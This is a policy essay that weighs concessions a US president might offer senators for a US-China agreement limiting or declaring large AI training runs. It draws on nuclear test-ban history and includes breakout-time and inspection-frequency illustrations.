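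Bessent has described continued progress by American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A senator who shares that view wants the activity that a restraint deal would limit, just as opponents of the test ban wanted nuclear tests in 1999. That senator might accept the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, because it does not slow the laboratories.

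## What could be offered for an AI restraint deal, and would it weaken the deal?

In 1963 President Kennedy could promise vigorous underground testing because the treaty left it legal. A president's promises for an AI deal would likewise depend on what the deal still allowed. The United States and China might agree only to tell each other about their largest training runs (the computations that produce AI models), or they might agree to stop those runs.

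### Two versions of a deal

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement of the milder kind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations, and could carry it out only under monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

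Daley sees this as a bargain in which both countries warn each other of advances, so they could keep building more powerful models but neither could easily surprise the other. He thinks it is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leading country that expected this would have little reason to warn the other.

A stricter version would ban runs above the threshold. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency before starting them, and smaller runs would need no approval. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial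 Superintelligence*. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since by their figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would set the threshold ten times higher. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

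These published proposals include versions of some concessions a president might offer senators, including permitted research, national intelligence gathering, chip controls and a right to withdraw. The other concessions discussed below are public laboratories, readiness to resume large training runs, annual certification, military adoption, larger chip production and cyber defence. These are inferences from the nuclear record, though other authors may have proposed them too.

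### Research below the threshold

The closest equivalent to a promise of vigorous underground testing is a promise of vigorous research with smaller training runs. It would address the fear that American laboratories would stagnate while China caught up. It would cost the government little, because companies pay for most of the work. Senators could also see whether the laboratories were still hiring and publishing.

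But the nuclear comparison fails here. Everyone could tell an underground test from an atmospheric one, and the fallout stopped no matter how much the laboratories learned underground. An AI threshold is only a proxy for a model's capability, which is what governments care about. Researchers who stay below the threshold can learn to reach the restricted capability with less computing.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If the threshold were 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the trend continued, in about three and a half years a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as a threshold run produces now. A single invention can also cut the number suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of 7.2, according to the same estimate.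 Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without another training run if they use more computing to work out each answer.

Permitted research would therefore undermine a ban directly. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing will not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that progress would continue if a treaty banned only large training runs or only research. The draft treaty accordingly restricts work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Scher concedes that a research ban looks hard to verify and calls this a weak point in the plan.

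Daley's agreement would be weakened less, because it does not forbid large runs. But important runs would gradually fall below the reporting threshold. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, the two governments would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds every year, which would bring more and more companies under monitoring.

Beijing would probably want the same freedom for its own laboratories, as Moscow did in 1963. Beijing might still suspect that open-ended research favoured the leading country, and Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead. A president could limit the promise to fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, for which the draft treaty already allows exceptions. That would weaken the deal less than an open-ended promise, though it would offer hawks less of what they want.

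### Readiness to resume large runs: an illustration

Senators would ask what the United States could do if China broke a ban. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs answered a similar question about the nuclear test ban by calling for readiness to resume atmospheric tests. For AI, readiness would mean keeping enough chips, power and trained staff together to start a large training run at short notice.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a published proposal. Suppose the United States keeps 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 percent of that speed. Nvidia's H100, which the draft treaty uses as its unit of computing, is about that fast. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then take:

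5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

If permitted research makes training three times as efficient, the same capability needs a third of the operations, and the run takes about 48 days. The table adds about four months to build a data centre, the fastest construction time that Finke reports. It leaves out the time to prepare data and test the finished model.

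| Starting position | Building | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large cluster, present methods | 120 days | 145 days | 265 days |
| Cluster ready, present methods | None | 145 days | 145 days |
| Cluster ready, threefold gain | None | 48 days | 48 days |
| Cluster ready, ninefold gain | None | 16 days | 16 days |

The third row would reassure an American hawk. If China cheated, the United States could have a comparable model seven weeks after deciding to build one, rather than nearly nine months after. China's advantage would be shorter, so the hawk could tolerate more doubt about whether inspectors would catch the cheating.

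Chinese officials would see from the same row that their warning had shrunk from 265 days to 48. In that time they would have to notice the run, decide what it meant and respond. They would probably keep a cluster of their own, which would shorten American warning as well. In a crisis, each government might then start a run because it feared the other was about to.

At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 100,000 chips would cost roughly $3.1 billion. Companies could use them to run permitted models for customers. Readiness to test in the atmosphere faded partly because of its cost, but AI readiness would probably last because revenue from those customers would cover much of its cost.

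For the same reason, it might win few votes. The United States would have most of these chips anyway and could keep them even if senators voted no. Delivery would also be awkward to check. Officials could time how quickly operators switched a cluster from serving customers to training, but a drill long enough to be convincing might itself be a training run that the deal bans.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving chips in place makes breakout time too short. If the parties decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the shorter time so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and enforcement to make up for it. Readiness is hardly a concession in Daley's agreement, since the laboratories would still be doing large runs.

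### Public laboratories, staff and computing

A promise to fund public AI laboratories would be modeled on the second safeguard of 1963. It would reassure senators who feared that the government would lose its experts or have to rely on companies' claims about what their models could do. At the same 2025 price, 10,000 chips for public researchers would cost about $310 million, not counting buildings, power and salaries.

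Congress could check the money, the staff and the number of chips, provided the promise named figures, which the test-ban safeguards did not.

The effect on the deal would depend on what the laboratories did. Work on safety, model testing and chip monitoring would help both governments keep the agreement. Under the draft treaty, member states would make voluntary contributions to an international agency for similar work. But a secret national programme to improve training methods would add to the capability that a ban restricts.

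Beijing could probably accept the first kind of laboratory. The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the United States and China to use their new dialogue to share good practice on evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The laboratories could contribute to that exchange, which would give Chinese officials some view of their work.

### Intelligence on foreign computing

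Better intelligence would address the fear of a hidden Chinese cluster. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Scher compares the power draw of one H100 to that of an average home, so 50,000 of them use about as much as a sizeable town. He is less sure that anyone could find smaller clusters.

The intelligence committees could track the spending and question the agencies in secret, but most senators would have to trust the committees. The promise would not change the limits on American training, and it might discourage cheating.

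The draft treaty expects each country to monitor the others with its own satellites and sensors, and forbids the others to interfere with them or deliberately conceal activity. It also permits cyber operations that respect international law. Beijing has little choice but to accept satellites, but it would find it much harder to tolerate American agencies hacking into its data centres, because an intruder who can count chips may also be able to copy a model. A president who wants to keep Beijing's cooperation could stress monitoring through satellites, power use and chip sales.

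### Annual certification and the right to leave

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's Safeguard F linked a yearly report on the nuclear stockpile to a plan for withdrawal. For AI, officials could certify each year that the United States would detect a forbidden training run in time to respond, and that the threshold still covered the models that mattered. If they could not certify both, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the deal.

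This would reassure senators who feared being trapped in an obsolete agreement, and it would cost little. Delivery would be easy to check because the government would be promising a document by a due date, the kind of promise it kept most reliably after New START. However, efficiency could triple between one certificate and the next, so officials might need to report every few months.

The length of notice for withdrawal matters more than it did for nuclear weapons. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction time, because members would need that much warning if a country outside the agreement had acquired enough chips to match the leaders and was starting to build. The draft treaty requires 12 months, during which the departing country would also have to hand over or disable its large clusters. It would therefore leave with no readiness, and few senators who wanted a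 hedge could accept that clause.

A long notice period can restore some of the warning time that research and readiness remove. If a training run takes 48 days, four months' notice would give the other side about 170 days before the model was finished, and 12 months' notice would give it more than 400. This helps only if a country withdraws openly, because a country that cheats gives no notice.

Chinese officials might read a yearly certificate as a yearly threat to leave, and prepare accordingly. They would have less reason to if both countries followed the same procedure and used shared data. Finke also suggests a fixed five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. This might please senators who dislike permanent bans, but Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the time before expiry preparing for larger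 runs.

### Military adoption of permitted AI

A president could offer the Joint Chiefs money to put existing models to wider use. This would address the commanders' fear that a deal would leave American forces behind, much as modernization did for New START. Congress could count the contracts and the systems delivered, but would find it harder to judge whether the systems worked.

Rushing military AI into use could be dangerous. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, cites a Military Times investigation of an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, in which Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. The investigation found that the Pentagon's Maven system had probably relied on old data that still marked the building as a military compound.

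Using finished models for logistics or surveillance adds little to the capability that a training limit restricts. Further training for military tasks may add more, and the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on such training. Secrecy is the larger problem for the deal, because the armed forces would want more clusters at sites they would not want Chinese inspectors to visit.

Beijing would probably see the promise as another way to gain a military advantage and match it. The Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions does not prevent either country from buying more AI.

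### Chips, export controls and cyber defence

Tighter export controls would please senators who think any pause helps China catch up, but Beijing already objects to the present ones. The November rules require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempt companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The trade truce between the United States and China lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

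The published proposals aim their controls at countries outside the agreement. Under the draft treaty, the international agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. If China joined, it could expect easier access to American chips, which is the opposite of what a hawkish senator would want in return for his vote.

Better tracking of smuggled chips would help enforce both American export controls and a treaty, since those chips evade the controls and would be missing from a treaty inventory. Officials could report seizures and compare sales records with the chips that inspectors found. Tracking would take up companies' time and reduce their privacy somewhat. Beijing would accept it more readily if it also applied to American chips.

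Export controls may also lose their value as a concession. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says Congress may move to restrict AI chip exports before the new members arrive in January. If the restrictions became law, senators would have them whether or not they approved a deal.

More chip factories in the United States would address the longer-term fear of losing the industrial lead. They would be expensive but easy to count, and they would increase the stock of chips available for a breakout. In the illustration, doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips cuts the time needed for the first run from 145 days to 72. Beijing would see the factories as future training capacity, and it would be right even if the chips' owners intended to use them only for business. Monitoring chips from the factory onwards, as the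 draft treaty requires, would reduce this concern but not remove it.

Cyber defence is more likely to support the agreement. Someone who steals a copy of a model gets its abilities without a training run, so a system that monitors training runs would miss the theft. Stronger security at the laboratories would close that gap and address the fear of Chinese theft. Independent teams could test whether the promised security was in place by trying to break in. The main drawbacks would be spending on security staff and slower work inside the laboratories.

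Beijing has little reason to object when an American company secures its models. It would be more suspicious of AI tools that search for flaws in software, because they can also find flaws in Chinese systems. A promise limited to laboratories, monitoring records and public services would be easier to defend than a promise of a general cyber programme.

### Could promises reduce the demand for inspections?

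In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. He expects the same argument over AI.

He describes a loop in which a country that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI speeds this up. It helps analysts detect more from the same records, but it also lets them infer more that is unrelated to compliance, such as when a laboratory runs its experiments or how reliable a country's chips are.

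The United States, like China, has feared disclosure. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that it rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about proprietary information. Governments in general have become reluctant to accept inspection. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A promise that persuaded senators to settle for less inspection access would therefore be valuable.

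In principle, a hedge could make less intrusive inspection acceptable. Suppose a senator will accept an expected loss of 2 units from undetected cheating. If a hidden Chinese training run would do 20 units of damage to the United States, she can tolerate a 10 percent chance of missing it. If side commitments halve the damage to 10 units, she can tolerate a 20 percent chance, so the deal can let inspectors see less.

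The argument fails if the same promises make cheating faster. Suppose inspectors check each cluster every 90 days, as often as the draft treaty has governments update their chip registers. They would catch a 145-day run with at least 55 days left, but a 48-day run could begin and end between two visits. Research and readiness might make a senator worry less about one missed run, but inspectors would still have to visit more often or use continuous monitoring, which the inspected country fears most.

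A low threshold makes this worse, because the cluster in the illustration would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, too soon for any schedule of visits to reliably interrupt the run. The draft therefore provides for continuous verification of how the chips are used.

Promises can also give inspectors more to examine. Military adoption of AI creates more secret clusters, and new factories put more chips into circulation. Ambitious intelligence programmes may lead Beijing to withhold records it would otherwise have shared, because it cannot know what other data American analysts will combine them with.

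Public laboratories are the best candidates for slowing the loop. Daley wants monitoring to reveal whether a run complied and as little else as possible, and he wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected. He also proposes testing possible evasions under assumptions both sides accept in advance, with independent replication and stated margins of error. Government scientists could begin this work before a treaty exists. The international group that developed monitoring for the test ban took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

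Daley expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it. They would not satisfy a senator who treated every imaginable evasion as proof that verification had failed.

### Which concessions erode the deal least?

The table below ranks the concessions by how much they would weaken a ban, starting with the least damaging. The ranking is a judgment based on these arguments. The last column gives each concession's effect on Daley's declaration agreement.

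| Rank | Concession | Basis | Effect on a ban | Effect on a declaration agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public laboratories for safety, testing and monitoring | Nuclear record; similar work in the draft treaty | Strengthens it | Strengthens it |
| 2 | Cyber defence of laboratories and records | Nuclear record | Protects against theft of models | The same |
| 3 | Intelligence by satellite and other remote means | Draft treaty and nuclear record | Discourages hidden runs | Discourages undeclared runs |
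| 4 | Annual certification with long notice | Nuclear record; withdrawal clause in published proposals | Makes it less certain to last | The same |
| 5 | Export-control enforcement | Published proposals, but against outsiders | Helps track chips; may cost Beijing's consent | The same |
| 6 | Military adoption of existing models | Nuclear record | Adds secret clusters | The same |
| 7 | More chip production | Nuclear record | Adds breakout capacity | Adds chips to monitor |
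| 8 | Readiness to resume large runs | Nuclear record | Shortens warning | Little, since large runs continue |
| 9 | Open-ended research below the threshold | Published proposals, with restrictions | Reaches the banned capability by another route | Moves important runs below the reporting line |

Research ranks below readiness because it erodes the limit even while both countries comply, and researchers can't unlearn a better method. Readiness does harm mainly when one country breaks out. A smaller reserve of chips and a longer notice period would reduce that harm.

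Hawks would probably rank the list in nearly the opposite order. They would value research, readiness and chip production most because these preserve the most American strength, but these also weaken the deal the most. The concessions at the top of the list weaken it less, but senators could get them without a deal, as with the safeguards of 1999. To give senators a reason to vote for the agreement, a president would have to offer money that Congress was otherwise unlikely to provide, and have it start only when the agreement did.
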